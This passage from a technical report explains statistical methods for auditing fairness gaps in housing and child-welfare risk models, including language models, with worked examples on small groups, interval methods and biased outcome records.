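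The lists also correlated only weakly with the city's two official scoring systems, with coefficients from −0.20 to 0.22. Pokharel and colleagues then measured how often each ranking placed a household that later received intensive housing help above one that did not. Guessing would give 50%. For single adults, the figure was 69% for the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, about 62% for Llama 3 and about 52% for DeepSeek's model. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, was between 51% and 57%. Caseworkers' decisions depend heavily on which places are free that week, so no ranking could have come near 100%.

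The researchers also examined which answers influenced each list. Having slept in a car had opposite effects on families' placement in Llama 3's first and second runs. Unanswered questions were often among the strongest influences for families and young people. This could create gaps between groups and is worth testing, because people who distrust an agency or struggle with the language of the form may leave more questions blank.

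Two studies of child welfare in Toronto also lack error rates by protected group. Moon and colleagues split the errors on individual notes only by length of case. The false positive rate peaked at 47% and then fell back to 38% in the longest cases. In the later study of scarce places, they compared only the selection rates of districts.

The later study's risk score, the share of a family's notes without progress on its plan, can mislead in the longest cases. As a case drags on, new problems often take priority over the plan. A parent who was supposed to work on contact with a child may be under house arrest and unable to visit, and the notes then cover other matters. Such notes raise the family's score, even if the caseworker and the family are dealing with what is now most urgent. The model's false positives in long cases, however, lower the score. Nobody has measured which effect is larger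 in each district, although splitting the 6,031 hand-labelled notes by district would allow a first attempt.

Other audits may exist that outsiders cannot read. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a conventional risk model for child welfare in southern South America. The model used 280 variables and data about 3.9 million children. The international institution that had paid for the system asked for an inspection, and the auditors delivered their report in March 2020. Neither the institution nor the ministry in charge ever published it.

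## How far can a gap measured on a small group be trusted?

A gap measured on a few dozen people depends heavily on which people are in the test set. This affects true positive rates (TPRs) more than selection rates, because a selection rate uses everyone in a group, while a TPR uses only those who have the outcome. If 20% of a group get housing, the group's TPR uses only a fifth of its members.

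If an agency only wants to know whether the model selected the same share of each group in the test set, it can count the selected clients without sampling error. Usually, it wants to know how the model will treat future clients. The test set is then a sample, and a different sample would have given a different gap.

### Why the true positive rate is noisier

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the model would show over a very large number of similar people. For a rate $r$ measured on $n$ people it is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For a gap between groups $a$ and $b$, Gottard, Verrina and Giordano (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees*, give the usual 95% interval, known as the Wald interval:

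$$\hat r_a - \hat r_b \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r_a(1-\hat r_a)}{n_a}+\frac{\hat r_b(1-\hat r_b)}{n_b}}.$$

The formula is the same for all three rates, but $n$ is the size of the whole group for a selection rate, the number of people with the outcome for a TPR, and the number without it for a false positive rate (FPR). If the base rate is $p$ and the TPR and selection rate are similar, the TPR's standard error is about $1/\sqrt{p}$ times the selection rate's. That is 2.2 times at a base rate of 20% and 4.5 times at 5%, which matters for rare outcomes such as a child's removal from home.

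An example about the size of the housing audit illustrates this. The 15% split that Lee and colleagues used implies a test set of about 71 clients, roughly 57 men and 14 women. The actual test may have been larger, so the example shows the scale of the problem, not their exact error. Suppose that 16 of the men and 4 of the women reached permanent housing, and that the model predicted these outcomes as follows.

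| | Men | Women | Gap, in points | Standard error | 95% interval | Effect of one woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17 of 57 (29.8%) | 4 of 14 (28.6%) | 1.3 | 13.5 | −25 to 28 | 7 |
| TPR | 12 of 16 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 25 | 27.2 | −28 to 78 | 25 |

The interval for the TPR gap is twice as wide as the one for the parity gap. Neither interval rules out a gap of zero or a large gap in either direction. The FPR gap has a standard error of 13.6 points, about the same as the parity gap's, because most people did not reach permanent housing. Equalised odds depends on both error rates, so the rarer outcome limits how precisely an auditor can test it. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a study of audit methods on synthetic medical data, puts the effective sample size at the number of people with the outcome in the smaller group, which makes it four here.

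Now suppose a new prompt changes one prediction from "street" to "permanent", for a woman who did reach permanent housing. The women's TPR rises to 3 of 4, and the TPR gap falls from 25 points to zero. Their selection rate rises to 5 of 14, so the parity gap grows from 1.3 points to 5.9. An audit table would show better equal opportunity and worse parity, but only one prediction changed, so noise alone could make the two metrics appear to conflict.

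Gaps also appear by chance when the model treats both groups identically. Their average size is about 0.8 times the gap's standard error. If the true selection rate were 30% for both men and women, the measured parity gap would average 11 points. If the true TPR were 70% for both, the measured TPR gap would average about 20 points. If each of the other three housing levels had about as many people, the largest of the four TPR gaps would average 37 points.

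In the housing audit, the maximum TPR deviation rose from 0.097 to 0.470 when Lee and colleagues added the cue about past housing to the fine-tuned model with summaries. With 4 women and 16 men at a level, one changed prediction moves the women's deviation from the overall rate by 20 points, so two changed predictions could produce such a rise. Under the assumptions above, a deviation of 0.47 for women would occur by chance at one of the four levels in about 6% of audits. That is unusual for a single model, but less surprising here because 0.470 is the largest figure among eleven models and several groups. The rise may be real, but it is too uncertain to serve as evidence that cues and summaries clash.

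To plan an audit, an analyst can turn the formula round and ask how many people it takes to detect a given gap. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding the gap with a 5% test, which requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[r_a(1-r_a)+r_b(1-r_b)\right]}{(r_a-r_b)^2}$$

people in each group. For TPRs of 70% and 60%, this gives about 350 people *with the outcome* in each group, or nearly 1,800 people per group at a base rate of 20%. To detect a gap between selection rates of 70% and 60%, 350 people per group would be enough. With four men for every woman, the TPR test needs about 230 women and 920 men who reached the level in question. At the proportions in the example, that means a test set of some 4,000 clients, and if the test set is 15% of the data, records on about 27,000.

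Detection of a gap improves only gradually as the group gets larger. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduced a 15-point gap and found that a significance test detected it in about 9% of runs with a group of 5 people and in about 95% with a group of 120.

Even a large audit can be too small to measure a TPR gap reliably. Field and colleagues' child-protection test covered 14,417 cases, and the county removed the child from home in about 15% of them. If half the children were Black and half white, which would give the narrowest intervals, the parity gap of 3.2 points would have a margin of error of 1.4 points, and the TPR gap of 2.9 points would have one of 4.2. The parity gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the TPR gap could be. The true margins are probably wider, because siblings tend to share an outcome and the formula treats every child as an independent case.

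### Why average and maximum gaps come out too large

Summaries of many gaps have a further problem, which is that they are too large on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove this for several common summaries, including the mean and maximum absolute deviations that Lee and colleagues report. Let $\hat r_k$ be the measured rate of group $k$, $r_k$ its true rate, and a bar the average over groups. Then

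$$E\left|\hat r_k-\bar{\hat r}\right| \;\geq\; \left|E\left(\hat r_k-\bar{\hat r}\right)\right| \;=\; \left|r_k-\bar r\right|.$$

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. The right side takes the absolute value after errors above and below the true value have cancelled, while the left side takes it before they can cancel. If the true deviation is zero, every error counts as a positive deviation. Averaging over groups or levels keeps this upward bias, and taking the maximum makes it worse by selecting the figure that error has inflated most.

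The bias differs between models, which complicates comparisons. The standard error of a rate depends on $r(1-r)$, so it is less than half as large for a rate of 5% as for a rate of 50%. A zero-shot model that predicts "shelter" for nearly everyone has TPRs close to 0% or 100%, so it will show smaller chance gaps than a fine-tuned model with mid-range TPRs on the same clients. Some of the rise in TPR deviations after fine-tuning in the housing audit could therefore be noise, alongside the reasons Lee and colleagues give.

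Dividing people into more and smaller groups also inflates the measured gap. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and every summary they tried exaggerated the true differences more as the number of groups grew. An agency that compared gaps across 40 language groups and 15 age groups could conclude that its model was less fair by language than by age, even if the true differences were the same.

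For one summary, the variance of the rates across $K$ groups, Lum and colleagues can calculate the bias exactly:

$$E\left[V(\hat r)\right] = V(r) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2, \qquad V(r)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

The added term is the average squared standard error. The correction estimates each $\sigma_k^2$ by $\hat r_k(1-\hat r_k)/n_k$, subtracts the average of these estimates from the measured variance, and replaces any negative result with zero. William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954 for a different purpose. In the housing example, the TPRs of 75% and 50% have a variance of 0.031 and an average squared standard error of 0.037. The corrected variance is zero, so the 25-point gap is no larger than expected from noise.

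An auditor also needs an interval around the summary, and the usual tool for that is the bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test set, with some people appearing twice and others not at all, recomputes the summary, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Lum and colleagues show that this adds noise a second time. The test set already differs from the population by chance, and each resample then differs from the test set by chance. The variance of a resampled rate is therefore nearly double:

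$$\frac{2r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}-\frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k^2}.$$

Their "double-corrected" version estimates this larger quantity in every resample and subtracts its average over the groups. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups of about 50 people each. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated case | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
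|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal group sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal group sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal group sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the first column are almost inevitable, since the true variance in those cases is zero and an uncorrected variance is practically never zero. The last two rows are better evidence, because the groups there really differed and ordinary bootstrap intervals still missed the true value at least 85% of the time.

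The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on American census data to predict high incomes, then compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in both comparisons, while the double-corrected intervals included zero.

The method has limits for an audit of 14 women. It corrects the variance but not the mean or maximum deviation, and Lum and colleagues tested it on far more groups, and larger ones. It also depends on estimated standard errors, which are unreliable in tiny groups. If the model is right about all four women, the estimated standard error of their TPR is zero and the method subtracts nothing for them.

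A permutation test avoids both problems and works with any summary. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the clients, recomputes the maximum deviation, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a deviation as large as the observed one. For equalised odds, the auditor has to shuffle labels only among people with the same recorded outcome, as Roy and colleagues do, because otherwise the shuffling would also erase any difference in base rates. The test shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce but does not give a range for its true size.

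### Intervals for a handful of people

The Wald interval performs worst when a group is small and its rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from census data, in which the model predicted a high income for neither girl in a group of two. The Wald interval for the gap in selection rates between them and everyone else ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which suggests near certainty from only two people. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two people with identical predictions always produces the same rate.

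**Score and exact intervals** fix this with little extra work. A score interval, such as Wilson's, includes every possible true rate that is consistent with the data, and it computes the standard error from each possible rate instead of the measured one. If the model is right about four women out of four, the Wald interval for their TPR is 100% to 100%, and Wilson's is 51% to 100%. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution and gives 40% to 100%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For the 25-point TPR gap in the housing example, combining the two groups' Wilson intervals by a standard method (Newcombe's) gives a range from −18 to 63 points.

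These intervals assume only that the cases are independent and come from the population of interest. Siblings' cases are not independent, and neither are Moon and colleagues' 6,031 notes, which came from only 100 families. An auditor can account for this by resampling whole families instead of single notes.

The intervals also do not account for repeated testing. Checking two metrics at four housing levels takes eight tests, which, if independent, would have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) combines Wilson intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. With eight tests, the significance level for each falls from 5% to 0.6%, and detecting the same gap needs about 60% more people.

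**Bernstein bounds** do without the normal distribution altogether. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, turns each person into a separate estimate of the gap. Someone in the first group contributes their prediction (1 or 0) divided by the group's share of the population, and someone in the second group contributes the same with a minus sign. The average of these contributions is the estimated gap $\bar\delta$. Bernstein's inequality then limits the chance that it is more than $t$ away from the true gap $\delta$:

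$$P\left(|\bar\delta-\delta|>t\right) \leq 2\exp\left(\frac{-nt^2}{2\sigma^2+\frac{2t}{3\gamma}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the contributions and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the smaller group's share. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for $t$ gives a 95% interval. The method works for statistical parity if the auditor includes everyone, and for equal opportunity if the auditor includes only people with the outcome. For equalised odds, separate bounds for the TPR and FPR gaps are safer than the single measure of error that Ethayarajh suggests, because that measure doesn't distinguish between the two gaps.

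The bound holds for any sample size as long as the cases are independent, $\gamma$ is right and the variance is known or overestimated, but it gives wide intervals. In Ethayarajh's test on a language dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time, even with 100 examples, so they were wider than necessary. Ethayarajh calculates that confirming a measured 5-point gap would take 11,903 examples, assuming two equal groups and the largest possible variance. The Wald formula needs about 1,540 in its own worst case. In the housing example, the Bernstein margin for the parity gap would be about 54 points either way, twice the Wald margin. The method suits an auditor who has thousands of cases and must be able to defend the interval against any objection.

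**Size-adaptive tests** choose the method according to the amount of data. Ferrara and colleagues count four cells, namely the people selected and not selected inside the group and outside it. If every cell has at least 30 people, they use the Wald interval. Otherwise they use a Bayesian model, which works in three steps:

1. Add one imaginary person to each of the four cells. This is the "flat prior", which expresses almost no prior knowledge.
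2. Draw thousands of sets of true shares that could plausibly have produced these counts, using a Dirichlet distribution, and compute the gap for each set.
3. Take the middle 95% of these gaps as the interval, and report a violation if it excludes zero.

For the people in the example who reached permanent housing, this gives an interval for the TPR gap of about −20 to 63 points, almost the same as the score method's.

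The imaginary people added by the prior have more influence when the group is small. For the two girls in the census data, the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points. It leans towards a gap in their favour, even though the model selected neither of them, because the flat prior pulls their rate towards 50%. A prior based on the training data gave −23.6 to 3.7. Ferrara and colleagues chose 30 as the switching point partly because the total number of violations in one dataset stopped changing at around 20. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests a higher threshold. In simulations with groups of 25 to 800 people, its large-sample formulas matched the actual detection rates closely only from about 200 people. However, it studied differences in ranking quality between two models, which may need more data than a simple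 rate.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model gives a favourable prediction to half of all clients, at least 9 members of a group of 10 must receive unfavourable predictions before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model gives a favourable prediction to only 10% of clients, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions. With 14 women in the test set and a model that rarely predicts permanent housing, no pattern of predictions could show that the model disadvantages women.

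These tests check whether a gap is exactly zero, which is often the wrong thing to check. In a large group, even a trivial gap will fail the test. Given enough data, a model with equal error rates will also fail a parity test whenever base rates differ. An agency that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points should instead check whether the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero.

### Getting more from the same records

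A better interval describes the uncertainty more accurately but does not reduce it. For a zero-shot model, the simplest way to reduce it is to test on every client, since the agency has not trained the model on any of its cases. With all 471 clients, about 27 women and 106 men would have reached permanent housing at the example's proportions, and the margin for the TPR gap would fall from 53 points to about 21. A fine-tuned model needs separate training data, but cross-validation has a similar effect. The developer divides the clients into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, then tests each model on the remaining part. Every client then gets one prediction from a model that was not trained on their outcome.

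**Repeated splits** show how much a result depends on who was in the test set. Ferrara and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into training and test cases 20 times, training a new model each time. For one small group in a dataset of criminal defendants, the measured parity gap exceeded 10 points in roughly half of the splits. An auditor with a fixed 10-point limit would have called the model fair or unfair depending on the split, whereas the size-adaptive test found no significant violation in any of them. Lee and colleagues tried two other splits to see whether they would improve the model, and report that they did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. They do not say how much the gaps varied, which would have been a useful measure of noise. Repeating a split cannot replace new data, because it reuses the same few women. The spread of results shows instability but is not a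 confidence interval.

**Semi-supervised auditing** uses people whose outcomes are unknown. Agencies often have many of them, such as recent clients or old files that nobody has had time to read. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, first obtain outcomes for a small random sample. Within each group, they fit a model that estimates the chance of the outcome from the audited model's score, its yes-or-no prediction and other facts about the person. They then apply it to everyone without a known outcome. If $m_i$ is the estimated chance for person $i$ and $\hat Y_i$ the audited model's prediction, a group's TPR is

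$$\widehat{TPR} = \frac{\sum_i \hat Y_i\, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

A person with a 30% chance of having the outcome counts as 0.3 of a person who has it. Because the estimation model includes the score and the prediction, the estimated TPR approaches the true TPR as data accumulate, even if the model is wrong in other respects. An auditor can compute selection rates from predictions alone, without this estimation.

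Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression in hospital records. Outcomes were known for 872 patients and unknown for another 28,766. Their method reduced the variance of the estimated TPR and FPR gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%. That narrows an interval by a quarter, which is useful but would only reduce the housing example's margin from 53 points to 40. The intervals also became less reliable when the smallest group had about 40 people with known outcomes.

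The main assumption is that the known outcomes come from a random sample. This is plausible when an agency chooses files at random for staff to read. Moon and colleagues labelled 6,031 of their 52,748 notes, and the assumption is plausible there only if the 100 families were chosen at random. It is doubtful when outcomes are missing because people lost touch with the service, since those people probably fared differently.

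**Pooling** uses information from larger groups in estimates for small ones. Its crudest form merges groups, as Lee and colleagues did with their racial category "Other". In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) discuss their earlier audit of a Covid-19 risk model, which combined all patients who were neither white nor Black, including Asian and American Indian patients. They came to think the combined result was of little use, because the model's errors probably differed between these groups and averaging hid the differences.

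An auditor can instead keep the groups separate and use a single regression to estimate the language model's performance on all of them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this for groups defined by several attributes at once and finds it considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. The estimate for older Black women, for example, can draw on data about older white women and younger Black women. This assumes that the effects of age, race and gender combine in a fairly regular way. The regression would tend to understate a problem that affects only older Black women, so the auditor needs to check how well it fits.

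Wastvedt and colleagues borrow from the overall error rate. By Bayes' rule, a group's FPR equals the overall FPR multiplied by a ratio:

$$FPR_a = FPR \times \frac{\text{group } a\text{'s share of the false positives}}{\text{group } a\text{'s share of everyone without the outcome}}.$$

In the invented agency, the overall FPR is 16%. Group B makes up 8 of the 32 false positives (25%) and 80 of the 200 people who were not housed (40%), so its FPR is 16% × 25/40 = 10%, as before. The gain comes from estimating these shares with regression models that use everyone's characteristics and, if necessary, a second dataset that contains neither predictions nor outcomes; the identity alone adds no information. In simulations, this gave usable estimates for groups in which the ordinary method sometimes had no cases to count.

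Wastvedt and colleagues base their estimates on the assumption that group membership does not help predict the outcome once the other recorded characteristics are known. They report that the estimates are robust to some violation of this assumption. It is still a strong assumption for housing, since landlords may treat two people with identical files differently because of their race, and auditors should not assume that such differences are absent.

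### The cost of leaving small groups out

Many auditors omit groups below a certain size. Lee and colleagues compared only men, women and three racial categories to avoid unstable estimates. This prevents false alarms, but nobody then checks how the model treats the people who are left out. Lum and colleagues warn that the practice can further marginalise already marginalised groups. The number of such groups grows quickly when auditors combine attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That is more than five groups for each client in the housing data.

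A milder alternative, which Kearns and others proposed in 2018, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom a fairness audit should protect. If women are 20% of clients, a 47-point gap for women counts as 9.4 points and passes a 10-point limit. With a 1-point limit, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a 100-point gap would pass. A group that is a small share of one dataset may still include many people.

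Weighting a gap by group size also discourages agencies from collecting more data on small groups, because the extra records can make a model look less fair. Suppose a model is right about 85% of all clients but only 15% of a certain group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the agency collects more records until the group makes up 20%, the same 70-point gap counts as 14 points.

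Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting one standard for all groups and deciding openly who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that the model is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes the opposite. In the housing example, the women's TPR of 2 out of 4 has a 90% interval from 9% to 91%. The optimist would accept the model for any required TPR up to 91%, and the pessimist only up to 9%. With so few women, the result depends almost entirely on the presumption. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's approach can also tempt an agency not to look for more data. Under the pessimist's approach, an agency can gain approval only by collecting enough. Both approaches test whether each group's rate is high enough, not whether the rates are equal, so neither is a test of equalised odds.

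When there are too few outcomes for any of these methods, an auditor can still change the gender or race in the files, as Rickman did. This removes the shortage of women but cannot measure a TPR gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing gaps even for small groups, along with the number of people, the interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. An undetected gap then counts as unresolved rather than absent. In the example, the entry for permanent housing would list a TPR gap of 25 points between men and women, with an interval from −18 to 63, based on 16 men and 4 women, and would mark the gap as unresolved.

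## What if the recorded outcome reflects past decisions?

Equalised odds is only as reliable as the recorded outcomes it uses, while statistical parity uses no outcomes. Bargh and colleagues point out that reliable outcome data do not always exist. More cases would reduce sampling error but would not correct a faulty record. In social services the recorded outcome is often something the agency did, such as removing a child, substantiating a report of maltreatment or offering a flat, rather than the harm or need the agency cares about. In the housing audit by Lee and colleagues, for example, a prediction of "permanent housing" would count as wrong if the client needed it but never received an offer.

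### Three faults in the record

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about from the label recorded in its place. The label can be a poor proxy for the outcome in several ways, three of which matter most when an auditor compares groups.

The label may measure the wrong thing. An American health algorithm predicted the cost of medical care instead of medical need, which produced racial disparities in access to care. Removal from home is a similar stand-in for harm to a child, since it also depends on the caseworker, the court and the supply of foster homes.

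The agency may also record the right outcome but miss more cases of it in one group. A family that avoids the agency, or a client whose language nobody on the outreach team speaks, may be in need without the files recording it.

Finally, the agency's help may change the outcome. If an investigation and services kept a child safe, the child looks in the data like one who was never at risk. Some outcomes are also missing for some people. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, the data show foster care only for cases that the agency chose to investigate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a gap computed only on people with an observed outcome can mask the true gap, and that a decision rule tuned to close the visible gap may learn to mask the true one. Analysts can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but then the predictor's errors enter the fairness metric.

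To find such faults, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others proposed. It involves imagining a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly. Such a model would satisfy equalised odds, so any remaining concern would be about the record or the use of the prediction.

### How under-recording hides a gap

Suppose an agency serves two groups of 200 people, and 100 people in each group need help. The agency has recorded the need of all 100 in group A but of only 50 in group B. A model flags people as in need, with these results:

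| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of those with recorded need | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
| Flagged, of those with unrecorded need | – | 10 of 50 |
| Flagged, of those without need | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| **Recorded TPR** | 80% | 80% |
| **Recorded FPR** | 20% | 20% |
| **True TPR** | 80% | 50% |
| **True FPR** | 20% | 20% |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 35% |

The model satisfies equalised odds exactly on the agency's data, but it actually identifies 80% of the people in need in group A and 50% in group B. The 15-point parity gap is the only sign of this difference.

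An analyst could easily mistake the 15-point parity gap for the effect of different base rates. The recorded base rates are 50% and 25%, so the base-rate term is 25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 15 points, which is the whole gap. But the true base rates are equal, and when they are used in the same formula, all 15 points come from the TPR gap (0.5 × 30).

However, the analyst's explanation might be right. Suppose that only 50 people in group B need help and the agency has recorded all of them. The agency would see the same numbers, but the true TPR would be 80% in both groups and the parity gap would reflect a real difference in need. To select half of group B, the agency would have to flag another 30 people, of whom at most 10 would be in need, whereas in the first case all 30 could be. The agency cannot tell from its table which case it is in, so it needs other evidence, such as a survey of need or a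 careful review of a random sample of files.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive the general rule. Let $\epsilon_g$ be the share of people in need in group $g$ whom the record misses, and let a tilde mark rates measured against the record. Then

$$TPR_g = (1-\epsilon_g)\,\widetilde{TPR}_g + \epsilon_g\,\widetilde{FPR}_g.$$

For group B this gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. If the recorded rates are equal in groups $a$ and $b$, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

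$$|TPR_a - TPR_b| = |\widetilde{TPR}-\widetilde{FPR}|\;|\epsilon_a-\epsilon_b|.$$

An equivalent formula holds for false positive rates, using the share of people wrongly recorded as in need. If recording errors are equally common in both groups, a model that satisfies equalised odds on the record therefore also satisfies it for actual need. Otherwise, the hidden gap grows as the model gets better at predicting the record. A perfect predictor of the agency's record would flag everyone in need in group A and half of those in need in group B, a gap of 50 points instead of 30.

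The derivation assumes that the model cannot distinguish people with unrecorded need from people without need. This is plausible for a model trained on the record, but perhaps less so for a language model that reads case notes and was not trained on the record. Suppose a model picks up signs of need in the notes and flags 30 of the 50 unrecorded people in group B instead of 10. The true TPR gap falls from 30 points to 10, and the parity gap falls from 15 to 5. But the 20 additional people count as false positives, so group B's recorded FPR rises to 33%, which creates an FPR gap of 13 points. An audit of equalised odds would therefore rate this model lower, even though it identifies more of the people in need.

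Constraining a model to satisfy the metric on faulty records can do more harm than leaving it unconstrained. Wang and colleagues took census data on income and flipped 30% of the women's outcomes at random, leaving the men's correct. They then trained a model with TPRs constrained to be equal. Its FPR was 84% for men and 78% for women, compared with 47% and 53% for an unconstrained model, so it barely distinguished between people with different outcomes. Accuracy fell more for the men, from 80% to 73%, although their records were correct.

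Collecting more data on a small group may not help much if the recorded outcomes are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares models trained on data with too few members of the disadvantaged group to models trained on data with biased outcomes. Biased outcomes had a considerably larger effect on fairness, mainly through the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

An agency rarely knows how many people in need its records miss, but it can calculate how many they would have to miss to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for criminal justice, where the data show arrests rather than offences. They found that even small biases in the record could call a fairness result into question. In the invented agency's case, if the record missed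 only eight people in need in group B, 4% of the group, and the model flagged none of them, the group's TPR would be 40 of 58, or 69%, which is low enough to break a 10-point tolerance.

The answer depends on which errors in the recorded outcome the analyst allows for. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces Fogliato and colleagues' bounds, then reverses their assumption about the direction of the errors. It warns that an unrealistic assumption makes the analysis dangerously misleading. In child protection, it is unsafe to exclude errors in either direction, because an agency can substantiate a false report or miss real harm.

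Evaluators can also test the model against several outcomes with different faults. Guerdan and colleagues list substantiated abuse, acceptance for services, re-referral, placement in foster care and hospitalisation. Hospitalisation seems especially useful because child-protection agencies don't decide it themselves. A gap that appears with one outcome but not another suggests a problem in at least one of the records.

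### When a language model writes the record

Agencies may hope to correct their data by having a language model extract outcomes from the case notes. Moon and colleagues did something similar when they compared Toronto districts using Llama 3.1's progress labels. They relied on their earlier check against hand-labelled notes from 100 families, which they had sampled at random within bands of case length.

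In that check, the model's false positive rate varied between 27% and 47% with the length of the case. If a group's cases tend to be longer, the extracted outcomes will contain more errors for that group. In an extreme case, the error rate would be 27% in one group and 47% in the other. If a predictor measured against these labels had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, its true FPR gap would be (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 points under Wang and colleagues' assumptions. Extracting outcomes from summaries carries the same risk. In Rickman's study, Gemma's summaries described women's health needs less fully than men's, so extracting need from them would probably under-record it for women.

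Using one language model both to extract the outcome and to predict it adds a further problem. If the model misreads a phrase the same way both times, the prediction and the outcome agree, and the audit does not detect the error. Hand-labelling a sample from each group, not just from the whole dataset, would expose both problems.

### Risk if the agency took no action

An agency's help can change the outcome it later records, and better recording does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring during girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Everyone who is tutored passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. The higher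 rate does not make the model unfair to boys, since those it flagged would have failed without tutoring.

Coston and colleagues therefore replace the observed outcome $Y$ with $Y^0$, the outcome a person would have if the agency took no action. Counterfactual equalised odds requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^0=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^0=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y=1 \text{ and } y=0.$$

They prove that equalised odds on observed outcomes implies this version only under a balance condition that there is no practical reason to expect. The condition is especially unlikely to hold where one group gets more help than another at the same level of risk.

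Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, show how far the two versions can diverge. In their simulated school, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Of those who need a tutor, 60% of the minority and 40% of the majority already have one. A model has an observed TPR of 80% and an observed FPR of 10% in both groups. If tutoring always works, every tutored student passes, and the model treats them like any other student who passes. Among students who would fail without a tutor, it then flags

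- 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% of the minority, and
- 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the majority.

The arithmetic is the same as for under-recording, with successful tutoring in place of missing records. If the school gave tutors only to the students the model flagged, the share of minority students in need who had a tutor would fall from 60% to 38%, because the model flags fewer of them when past tutoring has worked.

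The harm can also fall more heavily on the group that received less help. In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, the agency had treated 71% of one group and 40% of the other, and the model initially satisfied counterfactual equalised odds. After the researchers adjusted its scores to equalise the observed error rates, the counterfactual false negative rate, averaged over scores, rose from 50% in both groups to 58% in the more-treated group and 64% in the less-treated one. An agency therefore cannot tell from treatment rates alone which group has the higher counterfactual error rate.

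### Estimating an outcome that nobody observed

Nobody can observe what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation. Estimating it takes three assumptions:

1. For people on whom the agency took no action, the observed outcome is the outcome without action, and action on one case does not affect another.
2. The data include everything that influenced both the decision to act and the risk, so that among people with the same recorded characteristics the decision is unrelated to the risk.
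3. Everyone had some chance of no action.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend, and analysts cannot test it with the data. For example, a call screener may hear fear in a caller's voice that the form has no field for. Case notes might help, because they can contain what the worker knew, if the worker wrote them before the decision. The third assumption fails for the most urgent calls, which the agency always investigates, so analysts must leave those calls out.

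Under these assumptions, an analyst can estimate each person's risk without action, $\hat\mu_0$, from similar people on whom the agency did not act. A second model estimates $\hat\pi$, the chance that the agency would act. With $D=1$ for action and $D=0$ for none, the two combine into

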